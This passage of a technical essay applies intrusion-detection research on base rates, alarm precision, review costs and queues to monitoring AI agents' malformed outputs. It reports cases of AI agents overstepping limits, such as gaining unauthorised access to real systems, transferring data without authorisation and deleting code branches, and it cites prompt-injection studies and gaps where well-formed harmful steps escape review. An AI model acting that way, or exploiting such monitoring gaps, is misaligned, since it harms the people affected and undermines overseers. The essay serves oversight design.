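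The capture process can also create malformed packets, as it did in a traffic recording described in *Analysis of Anomalies in the Internet Traffic Observed at the Campus Network* (2017). The researchers noticed the problem only after merging many small files, and at first they mistook it for an anomaly in the traffic. Different analysis tools also handled the malformed packets differently. An AI company can make a similar mistake if its logging system cuts off long replies and an engineer later concludes that the model truncated them, which is another reason to store the raw text and the stop reason together.

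### Traffic normalisation

Network traffic can also be repaired. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normaliser, which sits between the internet and a site and corrects ambiguous packets before the monitor or the receiving computer reads them. They went through the packet header field by field, asking which values might cause trouble, how the device could correct them, and what legitimate use the correction would break. They found more than 70 possible corrections.

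Some corrections are safe. The standard requires one bit in the header to be 0, and if it arrives as 1, the normaliser clears it and keeps the packet. Discarding the packet would also have been defensible, but Handley and colleagues preferred to clear the bit because a future standard might use it, and connections that adopted that standard would still work. The normaliser also trims a packet that is longer than its stated length, but it discards one that is shorter because the missing part can't be reconstructed.

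Other corrections have side effects. Each packet carries a limit on how many more machines may forward it, and a packet with a low limit may pass the monitor but never reach its destination. The normaliser can remove this uncertainty by raising the limit. But that would break traceroute, a common diagnostic tool that sends packets with deliberately low limits, and a packet caught in a loop might circulate forever. Handley and colleagues left such choices to each site.

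Stripping a code fence from good JSON is like clearing the bit, but none of the normaliser's corrections is as risky as adding `building_` to a payee. The closest is its handling of a sender that transmits two different versions of the same data. The normaliser keeps the first version and overwrites the second with it. It can't tell which version is correct, but it ensures that the monitor and the receiving computer read the same one.

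That guarantee is useful for AI outputs too. For example, JSON parsers differ in which value they keep when a field appears twice, so a reviewer's software might display one payee while the bank's software pays another. The program should repair and parse the call once, then give the result to both the reviewer and the tool. It should also store the original call, since a repair removes evidence just as a retry does.

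A site could instead leave ambiguous packets alone and treat them as a sign of an attack. Handley and colleagues argued that this works badly because the alarm would indicate only that an attack might be in progress, without identifying it, and because ordinary traffic contains enough oddities to cause false alarms.

### Unusual and malicious

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) makes a broader argument about detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Researchers had published many of these detectors, but operators seldom used them, partly because of what Sommer and Paxson called a semantic gap. A detector can find that some activity differs from past traffic, but the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack. That depends partly on the site's own policy, which a detector cannot learn from the traffic.

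"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argues that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter trains on examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector usually has many examples of normal traffic and few or none of the attacks it is supposed to find. The paper recommends narrowing the task and starting with a clear idea of the threat.

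A recent experiment suggests that the gap remains. *Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested several machine-learning detectors on an industrial 5G network. Under baseline conditions, they raised false alarms on 3.5% to 4.9% of harmless traffic. With harmless variations in connectivity and no attack present, the rate rose to between 8.0% and 9.2%. Many of the false alarms, but not all, coincided with network events caused by the variations.

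A format check is simpler than these detectors because someone wrote down the rule and the program can report exactly which part an output broke. But an output that fails the check, like traffic the detectors flag, is not necessarily malicious. The schema requires a payee to start with a letter so that software can process it, and the rule's author was probably not thinking about fraud.

### Where the comparison fails

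Bro and Zeek mostly watch traffic while it continues to its destination. Paxson explains that the Berkeley laboratory preferred monitoring to blocking because its research was unclassified and a break-in usually meant lost time and some embarrassment. Paxson adds that other sites may have quite different priorities, and a company that pays bills probably does. The company is also in a better position, because its schema check runs before any money moves. It therefore loses little by logging the failure and carrying on, as long as the retry is safe, though network monitoring has no real equivalent to that retry.

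A network monitor can't ask a sender to rewrite a message. TCP resends lost data, but the copy must be exact, so the monitor Bro treated a difference between copies as grounds for an alarm. A model writes a new output on each retry, and the retry is useful only if something changes. If `888_7th_avenue` becomes `building_888_7th_avenue`, the retry has worked as intended. A change in a field that had already passed validation, such as the amount, is harder to explain, but it may still be ordinary variation. A company would need to measure how often such changes occur in harmless work before using them as an alarm.

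Models also break rules far more often than network software does. About one packet in 4,000 was abnormal on Ohio University's main link, while the most reliable model in Verma's study failed on about one attempt in 29. An action table can save people from having to review every log entry, but the log will still grow faster, relative to the work done, than a network monitor's log.

Network protocols change slowly. NOTIFY has been part of the DNS standards since 1996, so once Zeek's parser accepted it, the fix could last for years. A model's typical output can change with the next release, as it did when Claude Sonnet 5 began adding the code fences that Sonnet 4.6 had left out. A default table for model outputs should name the model and schema version it applies to, because an upgrade can change which failures are routine and which are unusual enough to investigate.

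## How much a malformed output says about danger

The chance that one of the example company's 20,000 malformed outputs is harmful depends partly on how well the format check separates harmful steps from harmless ones, but much more on how rare harmful steps are among all steps.

### Bayes' theorem for alarms

The agent described earlier made 1,000 payments, 10 of them harmful. Five of the harmful payments were malformed, and so were 99 of the harmless ones. The alarm precision is the share of malformed payments that were harmful, which here is 5 of 104, or 4.8%.

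The same calculation works for any rates. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. A share b × d of all steps is both harmful and malformed, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless and malformed, so

alarm precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Bayes' theorem relates an alarm's precision to its detection rate. People often confuse the two, but they can differ widely. Half of the harmful payments were malformed (the detection rate), but only about one in 21 malformed payments was harmful (the precision).

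The theorem is easier to use with odds. Dividing the harmful share by the harmless share gives

odds of harm after the alarm = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The first factor is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone sees the alarm, and the second is the likelihood ratio. The prior odds for the payments were 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives 5 to 99, a probability of 4.8%, as before. When harm is very rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so a ratio of 5 means a malformed output is about five times as likely to be harmful as an average step.

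### Two intrusions in a million records

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how common a condition is when interpreting a test for it. Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

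Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that each day writes 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in the million are intrusive. If a detector flagged all 20 but also raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, it would flag about ten harmless records, and its precision would be 66%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would flag about 1,000 harmless records, and its precision would fall to about 2%.

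The detection rate matters much less than the false alarm rate. If the detector missed 30% of the intrusive records, precision at the lower false alarm rate would fall only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms. Several detectors with published results had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for the imagined installation.

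Axelsson assumed the base rate instead of measuring it, and the ten records per intrusion raise the precision considerably. With only one record per intrusion, the same perfect detector would have a precision of 17%.

### One in 200,000

The example company's harmless steps fail the format check 2% of the time, which is 2,000 times the false alarm rate in Axelsson's better case. One step in a million is harmful, and 10% of those are malformed. The probability that a malformed output is harmful is therefore

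0.1 × 0.000001 / 0.02 = 0.000005

or 1 in 200,000. At 20,000 malformed outputs a day, that is one real case every ten days.

A malformed output does carry some information about danger. If the company reviewed 20,000 steps a day at random, it would find a harmful one only every 50 days, a rate of 1 in 1 million. But passing the check is hardly reassuring, since a well-formed step still has a 1 in 1.09 million chance of being harmful. Hiring more reviewers would not catch the nine in ten harmful steps that never enter the queue.

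The 10% is a guess, but the answer can't improve much even if the guess is far too low. If every harmful step were malformed, the likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.02, or 50, and a malformed output would be harmful with probability 1 in 20,000. A real search came close to this limit. The first scan in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts flagged 1.9% of them, including those of all four known incidents, for a likelihood ratio of about 52. Those incidents comprised seven runs, so about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million was a real case. (The scan may have missed incidents that nobody knows about, in which case its true ratio was lower.)

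Detectors built specially for AI agents have the same difficulty. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in eleven evaluations. They then tested their own detectors at lower rates. One caught 77.1% of attacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Its precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacked and 0.4% when 0.1% were. A detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) had a precision of 97% to 99%, but 87% of the runs in its test set were failures.

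The likelihood ratio is a better basis for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on how many attacks the tester included. *StepShield* (2026) compared two ways of spotting agents that had gone wrong. A check based on fixed patterns caught 86% of them but also flagged 78% of harmless cases, a ratio of 1.1, which is hardly better than picking cases at random. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6% of harmless cases, a ratio of 17. At the example company's base rate, though, only about one in 59,000 of the judge's alarms would be real.

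### Four years of alerts at a research centre

Few organisations publish what their alerts turned out to be. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois is one exception. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million alerts that Zeek raised there between 2018 and 2022. The centre received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020. From December 2020, with better-tuned rules, it received about 24,000 a day, and a new system dealt with nearly half of those automatically.

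Yang and colleagues worked with the centre's security staff to sort the 14.4 million alerts of the second period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True attack (the attacker got in or did damage) | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alarm that correctly matched its rule but has a harmless explanation. About 2.7 million of these came from outside security firms testing the network, and 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed. An alarm on the payee `888_7th_avenue` is also a benign trigger if the value is only a street address, because the schema forbids that value.

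One alert in 13,000 came from a true attack, compared with 1 in 200,000 at the example company. The share was higher because a single break-in in November 2021, through a database account that had no password, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 true alerts. Without that break-in, the share would have been about one in 1.1 million. Its first alert came about two minutes after the attacker got in, when the captured server began scanning other computers.

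Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no useful alert. In one of them, an intruder used a compromised account to take a small amount of data. The centre learned of all four from users or other sources. These attacks resemble the harmful steps that pass a format check, because the traffic broke no rule.

The table also shows that the share of alerts worth having depends on what counts as real. If the centre wanted to hear about every attempt, more than a quarter of its alerts would be worth having. An AI company likewise has to decide whether to count a hidden instruction that its model read and ignored. The example's figure of one in a million covers only steps that would do harm, so it excludes such attempts.

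OpenAI's alert counts for its own coding agents are also low. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts among tens of millions of sessions over five months. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests, and there were no alerts of the highest severity in real use.

### An unknown and uneven base rate

One objection is that a real company would not know its base rate, which probably varies a lot between kinds of work.

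If the likelihood ratio stays at 5, the result changes in proportion to the base rate. Readers who prefer a different base rate can substitute it, so not knowing the rate is less of a problem than it seems.

| Base rate | Harmful steps a day | Chance that a malformed output is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
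| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 2,000 |

The base rate of harmful steps would have to be about 1 in 500 for even one malformed output in 100 to be harmful. That would be 2,000 harmful steps a day, and a company with that many bad payments would presumably hear about them from its bank.

The little evidence on real rates is consistent with very low figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that under 0.0002% of outputs (two in a million) involved an unauthorised data transfer and under 0.01% (one in 10,000) involved working around a restriction. Both figures cover only what Anthropic's monitoring detected.

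A more serious problem is that the risk is uneven across runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a first search of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Six of them, or one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access to real systems. A later search of 481 million transcripts found seven such runs, or one in 69 million. All seven came from cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. Applying the one-in-69-million rate to the first group of runs would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 3,000.

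The company should therefore set a separate prior for each context. Suppose it divides its steps by whether the agent has read text from outside the company and whether the agent has credentials that can move money. The split below is invented, like the rest of the example, and every row uses the same 2% failure rate and 10% detection rate.

| Context | Steps a day | Harmful steps a day | Base rate | Malformed outputs a day | Chance that one is harmful |
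| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside text and payment credentials | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 200 | 1 in 4,000 |
| One of the two | 190,000 | 0.4 | 1 in 475,000 | 3,800 | 1 in 95,000 |
| Neither | 800,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 8 million | 16,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |

The first row contains 1% of the malformed outputs and half of the harmful ones. A malformed output there is 400 times as likely to be harmful as one in the last row, although the format check is no more informative. Whether a 1 in 4,000 chance of harm justifies a review depends on the cost of the review and the size of the loss, but the company has a stronger case for ignoring the last row.

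Reading outside text does not by itself make a step dangerous. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for instructions aimed at AI models and confirmed them on 9,676, or about one page in 124,000. When they tested 13 models on such pages, the models obeyed at most 8% of the time. An agent that read one random page per step would thus follow a planted instruction less than once in 1.5 million steps. The search relied on known phrases, so it will have missed some instructions. More importantly, an invoice sent to a payments agent isn't a random page, because a thief can choose to put an instruction there. The rate also changes over time. Google researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* saw malicious instructions on the web rise by 32% between November 2025 and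 February 2026.

The likelihood ratio can vary with context too. Khodayari and colleagues found that the most common planted instructions included demands to return random numbers, stop with an error or repeat a fixed string forever. A model that followed one of these would probably fail a format check. For this reason, *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), which concerns AI systems that detect phishing, treats major schema violations as possible signs of manipulation. If half of the harmful steps in the table's first row were malformed, the likelihood ratio there would be 25 and the chance of harm 1 in 800. But an instruction to redirect a payment succeeds only if the call is valid, so format failures may mostly reveal cruder attempts.

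The likelihood ratio also falls when the harmless work in a context is messier. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of a deliberately difficult set. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% with the ordinary sessions and 3.9% with the difficult ones. If badly scanned invoices made 10% of harmless payment calls fail, a 10% detection rate would give a ratio of 1, and a failure would be no evidence of danger.

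### Harmful events in clusters

The average of one harmful step a day could also come from 100 harmful steps on one day in every 100, for example because many agents read the same hostile page. About 10 of the 20,000 malformed outputs on that day would be harmful, or one in 2,000, and none would be harmful on the other 99 days.

Reviewers are more likely to discover an incident with many harmful steps than one with a single harmful step. Suppose 10% of harmful steps are malformed and reviewers read 10% of malformed outputs. They then have a 1% chance of seeing any given harmful step, but a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of seeing at least one of 100.

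That calculation assumes that each step fails the check independently, which is doubtful when the steps share a cause. If the hostile page led every agent to write the same valid call, none of the 100 would fail, and the reviewers would see nothing. Alarms tend to cluster. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), 59% of the agents' runs had at least one flag, compared with the roughly 69% expected if flags were independent and occurred at the monitor's nominal rate of 5% of calls. In the extreme case where all 100 steps fail or none does, the company has a 10% chance of catching the incident even if it reads every malformed output.

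Once a reviewer confirms one harmful step, related steps are more likely than the one-in-a-million base rate to be harmful. The company can look up every other step that read the same page or paid the same account, including well-formed steps that the format check could not have flagged. Yang and colleagues did a similar search for the attacker's address from the database break-in. They found that it had been used to scan the centre's network on five days about a month earlier, setting off five alerts that had not stood out at the time.

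### Estimating the likelihood ratio

There seems to be no published measurement of how much more often harmful outputs fail a format check than harmless ones, so a company would have to estimate the ratio from its own records. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless outputs that fail, is the easier of the two rates to estimate. It is almost the same as the overall failure rate, which the company can measure closely from a single day's log.

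The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires a set of steps that someone has already identified as harmful. The company looks up the first attempt at each step, before any retry, and counts how many failed the check. The next table shows how precisely such a count can estimate the rate if exactly 10% of those attempts failed. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which contain the rates reasonably compatible with the count.

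| Harmful steps found | Malformed | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a malformed output is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% | 0.1 to 22 | 1 in 8 million to 1 in 45,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 2.5 to 8.8 | 1 in 410,000 to 1 in 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 4.1 to 6.0 | 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 170,000 |

Ten cases are too few to show whether malformed outputs are more or less dangerous than average. At one harmful step a day, the company would need more than three months to collect 100, even if it found every one.

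A signal that catches most harmful cases is easier to measure. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, gives Anthropic's test results for auto mode, a feature of its coding tool that uses classifiers to approve or block an agent's actions. The classifiers missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping and wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 200. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but the ratio would still be between about 175 and 230.

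A small sample of harmless cases can mislead as well. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which read the full text of each session, caught 76.3% of attacks and raised no false alarms in 825 harmless sessions. Those figures give an infinite likelihood ratio, but they are also compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 0.4%, and at 0.4% the ratio would be about 190.

That detector's worse problem, which no confidence interval would reveal, was that it had learned the stock phrases of the program that generated its training data. On sessions from a different benchmark, it did no better than chance, and at its original threshold it flagged nothing. A company that writes its own harmful examples to measure how often they fail the format check could make the same mistake.

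Real cases avoid this, provided the company did not find them through the format check. If reviewers read only malformed outputs, every harmful step they find will be malformed, and the check will appear to catch all harmful steps. Complaints, bank disputes and incident reports are better sources. Anthropic, for instance, keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, including a case where an agent deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction. People tend to notice such damage whether or not the tool call was well formed, but less visible harm may never be logged.

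The cases also need to be separate events. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first search involved break-ins at the same organisation during the same test, so they are closer to one case than to four. The research centre's 1,114 alerts from true attacks came from only three attacks, so they are also a small sample.

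## The costs of resampling, deferring and auditing at scale

A malformed output at the example company has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being harmful. Even at those odds, the company should review every one if a review cost one cent and the possible loss was $1 million. The decision depends on the price of the review, the damage it can still prevent and the harm caused by delaying the work.

| Response | Cost per case | Harm it can still prevent | Evidence it keeps |
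| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resample | Another model call and a few seconds | Almost none | Only what the program saves before retrying |
| Defer | A review, plus the delay to the work | Nearly all the harm that the reviewer recognises | The held call and its context |
| Audit | A review, plus storage of the record | Whatever the company can still undo, and any repeats | The rejected call, the retry and what happened next |

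Resampling takes little enough compute to be the default. In Verma's study, retries fixed nearly all the failures, with one to three more model calls for each. But a retry doesn't stop a harmful step, so a company can justify escalation only by the losses a review would prevent.

### The threshold for escalation

Let p be the chance that a case is harmful, L the loss if the harm goes ahead, s the share of that loss the response would prevent, c the cost of the review and w the cost of the delay. On average, escalation is worthwhile if

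p × L × s > c + w

An audit doesn't hold up the work, so its w is zero. When a person audits an average malformed output at the example company, p is 1 in 200,000 and c is $2.50. Even if the audit prevented the whole loss, it would be worthwhile only for losses above $500,000.

Parts of this rule come from research on intrusion detection. Lee, Fan and colleagues argued in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* that a firm should respond to an attack only if the damage would be at least as large as the cost of responding, and otherwise just log it. On their scale, a remote attacker who takes full control of a computer does 100 points of damage and costs 60 to deal with. A scan for open ports does 2 points of damage and costs 5, so the firm would only log it. Their comparison has no p because it applies to an attack that someone has already identified.

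*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models the expected share of damage recovered through review, s, as the chance that the reviewer recognises a real attack multiplied by the share of the damage that the firm can then recover. If a reviewer recognises 90% of bad payments but the bank can return only 30% of the money, s is 27%.

The threshold also shows how strong an alarm must be to justify a response. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, considered a case where missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. They counted slower service for users during an investigation as part of the cost of a false alarm, which is one reason to include w. At the setting best suited to rare intrusions, their example detector caught 60% of them and flagged 2 in 100,000 harmless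 sessions, a likelihood ratio of 30,000. Its alarms were worth answering if at least one session in 15 million was an intrusion.

The format check at the example company has a likelihood ratio of only 5. If a missed case is 500 times as bad as a needless review, as before, a format failure would be worth reviewing only if at least one step in 2,500 was harmful. At the company's base rate of one in a million, a missed case would have to be 200,000 times as bad as a needless review to justify reviewing the failure.

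L is often hard to put in dollars, for example when an agent might leak medical records. Lee and colleagues warn that trying to reduce every cost to money and probabilities is usually misleading, and recommend comparing rough magnitudes. A rough comparison is often enough here, because p differs by a factor of 400 between the company's safest and riskiest contexts.

### Reversible and irreversible steps

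Suppose the rejected payee `888_7th_avenue` was attached to a $40,000 payment. The agent reads outside text and can move money, so the chance of harm is about 1 in 4,000, and the expected loss, p × L, is about $10. Suppose also a reviewer would recognise 90% of bad payments.

If the program defers the payment, no money has left, so s is 90% and the review saves $9 on average. If the program lets the retry go through and a person audits it the next day, the bank may be able to recover only 30% of the money. Then s is 27% and the saving is $2.70, barely more than the $2.50 the review costs. Deferring saves $6.30 more than auditing, so it is the better choice if the delay costs less than $6.30. In general, when the two reviews cost the same, deferring is better than auditing if

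p × L × (s when deferring − s when auditing) > w

For a reversible step, the two values of s are almost equal. If the agent files an invoice under the wrong supplier and the accounting software keeps the old version, an audit a day later can correct the error. The left side is then close to zero, so even a small delay makes deferral the worse choice. If the agent is about to delete the only copy of a database, an audit can't recover any of it, so the left side is at its maximum.

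Many steps are only partly reversible, because the recoverable share falls with time. Lee and colleagues account for this by adding part of the damage to the cost of every successful response, and the size of that part depends on how far the attack had got. The company might recover most of a transfer within an hour but very little after a month, so it should audit payments soon after they are made.

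An audit of an irreversible step can still be worthwhile. If a hidden line in one invoice would redirect ten payments, an audit that catches the first can't recover it but lets the company stop the other nine. L should include losses the audit can prevent.

Whether human review of a deferred payment is worth its cost depends as much on the size of the payment as on the odds of harm. If the chance of harm is 1 in 4,000 and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful cases, review costs more than it saves for any payment under about $11,000, even if the delay costs nothing.

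### Human and automated review at the example company

Having people review every malformed output would cost $50,000 a day. With one real case every ten days, that comes to $500,000 per real case. This assumes the reviewers recognise every real case, which is optimistic.

Automated review, for example by a second language model, costs $0.02 a case, or $400 a day. If it detects 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, and people review only what it flags, they would review about 20 cases a day, which would take an hour and cost $50. About one in 250 of those cases would be real. The total cost would be $450 a day to find 0.08 real cases, or about $5,600 per real case found.

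| Arrangement | Cases people see a day | Total cost a day | Real cases found | Cost per real case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People review every malformed output | 20,000 | $50,000 | One every 10 days | $500,000 |
| Automated review first, 0.1% false alarms | 20 | $450 | One every 12.5 days | $5,600 |
| Automated review first, 1% false alarms | 200 | $900 | One every 12.5 days | $11,300 |
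| Automated review of all 1,000,000 steps, 0.1% false alarms | 1,001 | $22,500 | Four every 5 days | $28,100 |

The two-stage arrangement misses one in five of the real cases that full human review would find. Catching those as well would cost the company another $49,550 a day and find one extra case every 50 days, at about $2.5 million per case. Few companies would pay that to catch an ordinary payment error, though a company whose agents could cause a disaster might.

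The last row of the table assumes that the automated reviewer is as accurate on valid steps as on malformed ones. Finding each harmful step by reviewing everything then costs five times as much as finding one among malformed outputs, because malformed outputs are five times as likely to be harmful. But reviewing everything finds ten times as many harmful steps. If a typical harmful step would cost the company $50,000 and a review could prevent most of that loss, the company should review all million steps automatically. If the typical loss were $10,000, it should review only the malformed ones.

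These results are sensitive to the false alarm rate. The language-model judge in *StepShield*, which has a false alarm rate of 5.6%, would send about 1,120 of the company's malformed outputs to people each day. Reviewing them would take 56 hours, and each real case would cost about $33,500.

Context makes an even larger difference. The next table shows the cost per real case found among malformed outputs for the three contexts from the earlier calculation, using the automated reviewer with a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

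| Context | People review everything | Automated review first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside text and payment credentials | $10,000 | $115 |
| One of the two | $237,500 | $2,700 |
| Neither | $4 million | $45,000 |

The riskiest context produces only 200 malformed outputs a day. People could read all of them in ten hours for $500, which may well be worth it if the payments are large.

### Queues

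The price of $2.50 a case covers the three minutes of reading but not the time a case spends waiting for a reviewer, which can be much longer.

A single reviewer who takes three minutes a case can handle 20 an hour. If cases arrived exactly every three minutes and each took exactly three minutes, nobody would ever wait. Real cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Yue, Cakanyildirim and Ryu, in *A Queuing Formulation of Intrusion Detection with Active and Passive Responses*, use the simplest standard model of this, where the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

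1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in cases per hour.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 19 |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours | 39 |

An 8% increase in arrivals, from 18 to 19.5 an hour, quadruples the average time. A reviewer can't save ten idle minutes for a busy spell later, and with so little spare capacity a backlog takes a long time to clear. At 20 arrivals an hour the backlog grows without limit. When a reviewer is busy 90% of the time, a little more work sharply increases the delay, though a manager may think there is room for it.

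The delay also affects the threshold. Suppose each hour of waiting costs $4 for the $40,000 payment described above. At 18 arrivals an hour, the review and the delay together cost $4.50, which is less than the $9 that deferring saves. At 19.5 arrivals an hour, they cost $10.50, so deferring the same payment loses money.

The formula also assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. This is too optimistic for malformed outputs, because a fault in the software around a model can produce hundreds at once. If 200 extra cases arrived together while ordinary cases kept arriving at 18 an hour, the reviewer could handle only two of the extra cases an hour and would need about 100 hours to clear them.

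With automated review first, people at the example company see only 20 cases a day, so the delay depends on when someone is at work rather than on congestion. If one person reviews the cases each morning, a payment that the program holds just afterwards will wait a whole day. Keeping a reviewer on duty day and night, at the same $50 an hour, would cost $1,200 a day and raise the cost per real case from $5,600 to $20,000, unless the reviewer had other work between cases.

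### Blocking first or investigating later

Network security involves a similar choice between deferring and auditing. Under what Yue and colleagues call active response, the detection system cuts off a suspicious connection immediately, so a slow investigation queue mostly hurts harmless users who have lost their connection. Under passive response, the connection continues until someone investigates, so a slow queue gives attackers more time to do damage.

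Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, found that a high damage cost from attacks is not enough by itself to make blocking the best choice. In their model, a firm can investigate alarms, reject them outright, or do some of each, and the best mixture also depends on how fast alarms accumulate and how fast staff can clear them. An AI company may be able to let some risky but recoverable steps proceed if its reviewers answer within minutes, but the same policy would be reckless with a two-day backlog.

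The choice of response also affects how sensitive the alarm should be. *A cost-based analysis of intrusion detection system configuration* (2010) finds that the best setting is lower under active response than under passive response, so a firm should set its system to raise fewer alarms when each one blocks traffic. The example company could likewise hold payments only for a short list of failures and audit a much longer list.

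Ryu and Rhee (2008), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems Under a Resource Constraint*, studied firms with too few staff to inspect every alarm immediately. They argued that models that assume an immediate response to every alarm overestimate a detector's value, and that a firm should consider its inspection capacity when choosing the detector's setting.

A calculation for the example company shows why. Suppose people have one hour a day for review, enough for 20 cases, and the automated reviewer has two settings. The sensitive setting detects 90% of real cases with 1% false alarms, so it flags 200 cases a day, and people can read only a tenth of them. If they pick at random, they find one real case every 111 days. The stricter setting detects 80% with 0.1% false alarms and flags 20 cases a day. People can read all of these, so they find one real case every 12.5 days, almost nine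 times as often.

### When a detector increases losses

So far p has been fixed, but an attacker may change tactics in response to the company's rule. Cavusoglu and colleagues model this as a game between a firm that decides how much activity to check and hackers who decide whether to attack. They find that adding a detector can raise the firm's total losses.

Suppose hackers will stop only if they face at least a 30% chance of getting caught. Without a detector, the firm checks activity at random. In the model, attacks settle at the level where the benefit of checking equals its cost, because the firm would check more if attacks were more common and stop checking if they were rarer.

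Suppose the firm installs a detector that is too weak to deter hackers even if staff investigate every alarm. The firm still has to check some of the activity that raised no alarm. That activity is safer than average because the detector has already flagged some of the attacks, so checking it is worthwhile only if attacks overall are more common than before. Attacks therefore settle at a higher level than they would without the detector. A better detector avoids this because the firm can deter hackers by investigating only some of its alarms.

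Their later paper, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, states the condition more simply. A detector has positive value only if its detection rate exceeds a critical level, which depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. The paper attributes the benefit to deterrence and adds that a firm is never worse off with a detector if it sets the detector optimally for its environment.

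The result doesn't transfer exactly to format checks. The 2002 model assumes that the detector catches more than half of attacks, while the example company's format check catches 10% of harmful steps. Deterrence also doesn't apply to server faults or a model's honest mistakes. But a thief who knew that the company reviewed only malformed payments would have a strong incentive to submit valid ones. The company should therefore not cut its checks on valid payments to free up resources for reviewing malformed ones.

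The cost threshold has the same weakness, since it treats p as given. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) compares the threshold with a game-theoretic model of the attacker's choices. Firms usually had lower costs with the game-theoretic model, because the threshold often made the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. But the model requires estimates of what attackers want, which are harder to get than an estimate of how often they attack. For most companies the threshold is probably more practical, as long as they estimate p again after changing the rule.

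### False positive rates in production

The two-stage calculation assumes that automated review flags 0.1% of harmless cases. Some safety classifiers, models that check conversations for dangerous content, have had lower false-positive rates on real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic ran on production traffic for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, so the classifiers' decisions didn't affect users. A first check, which uses very little compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already made, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more. The full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in 100 of the cases that reached the second stage would have been refused.

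| Classifier system | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Production queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with the very cheap check | 3.5% | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier published version of the system added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new system adds about 1% to computing costs.

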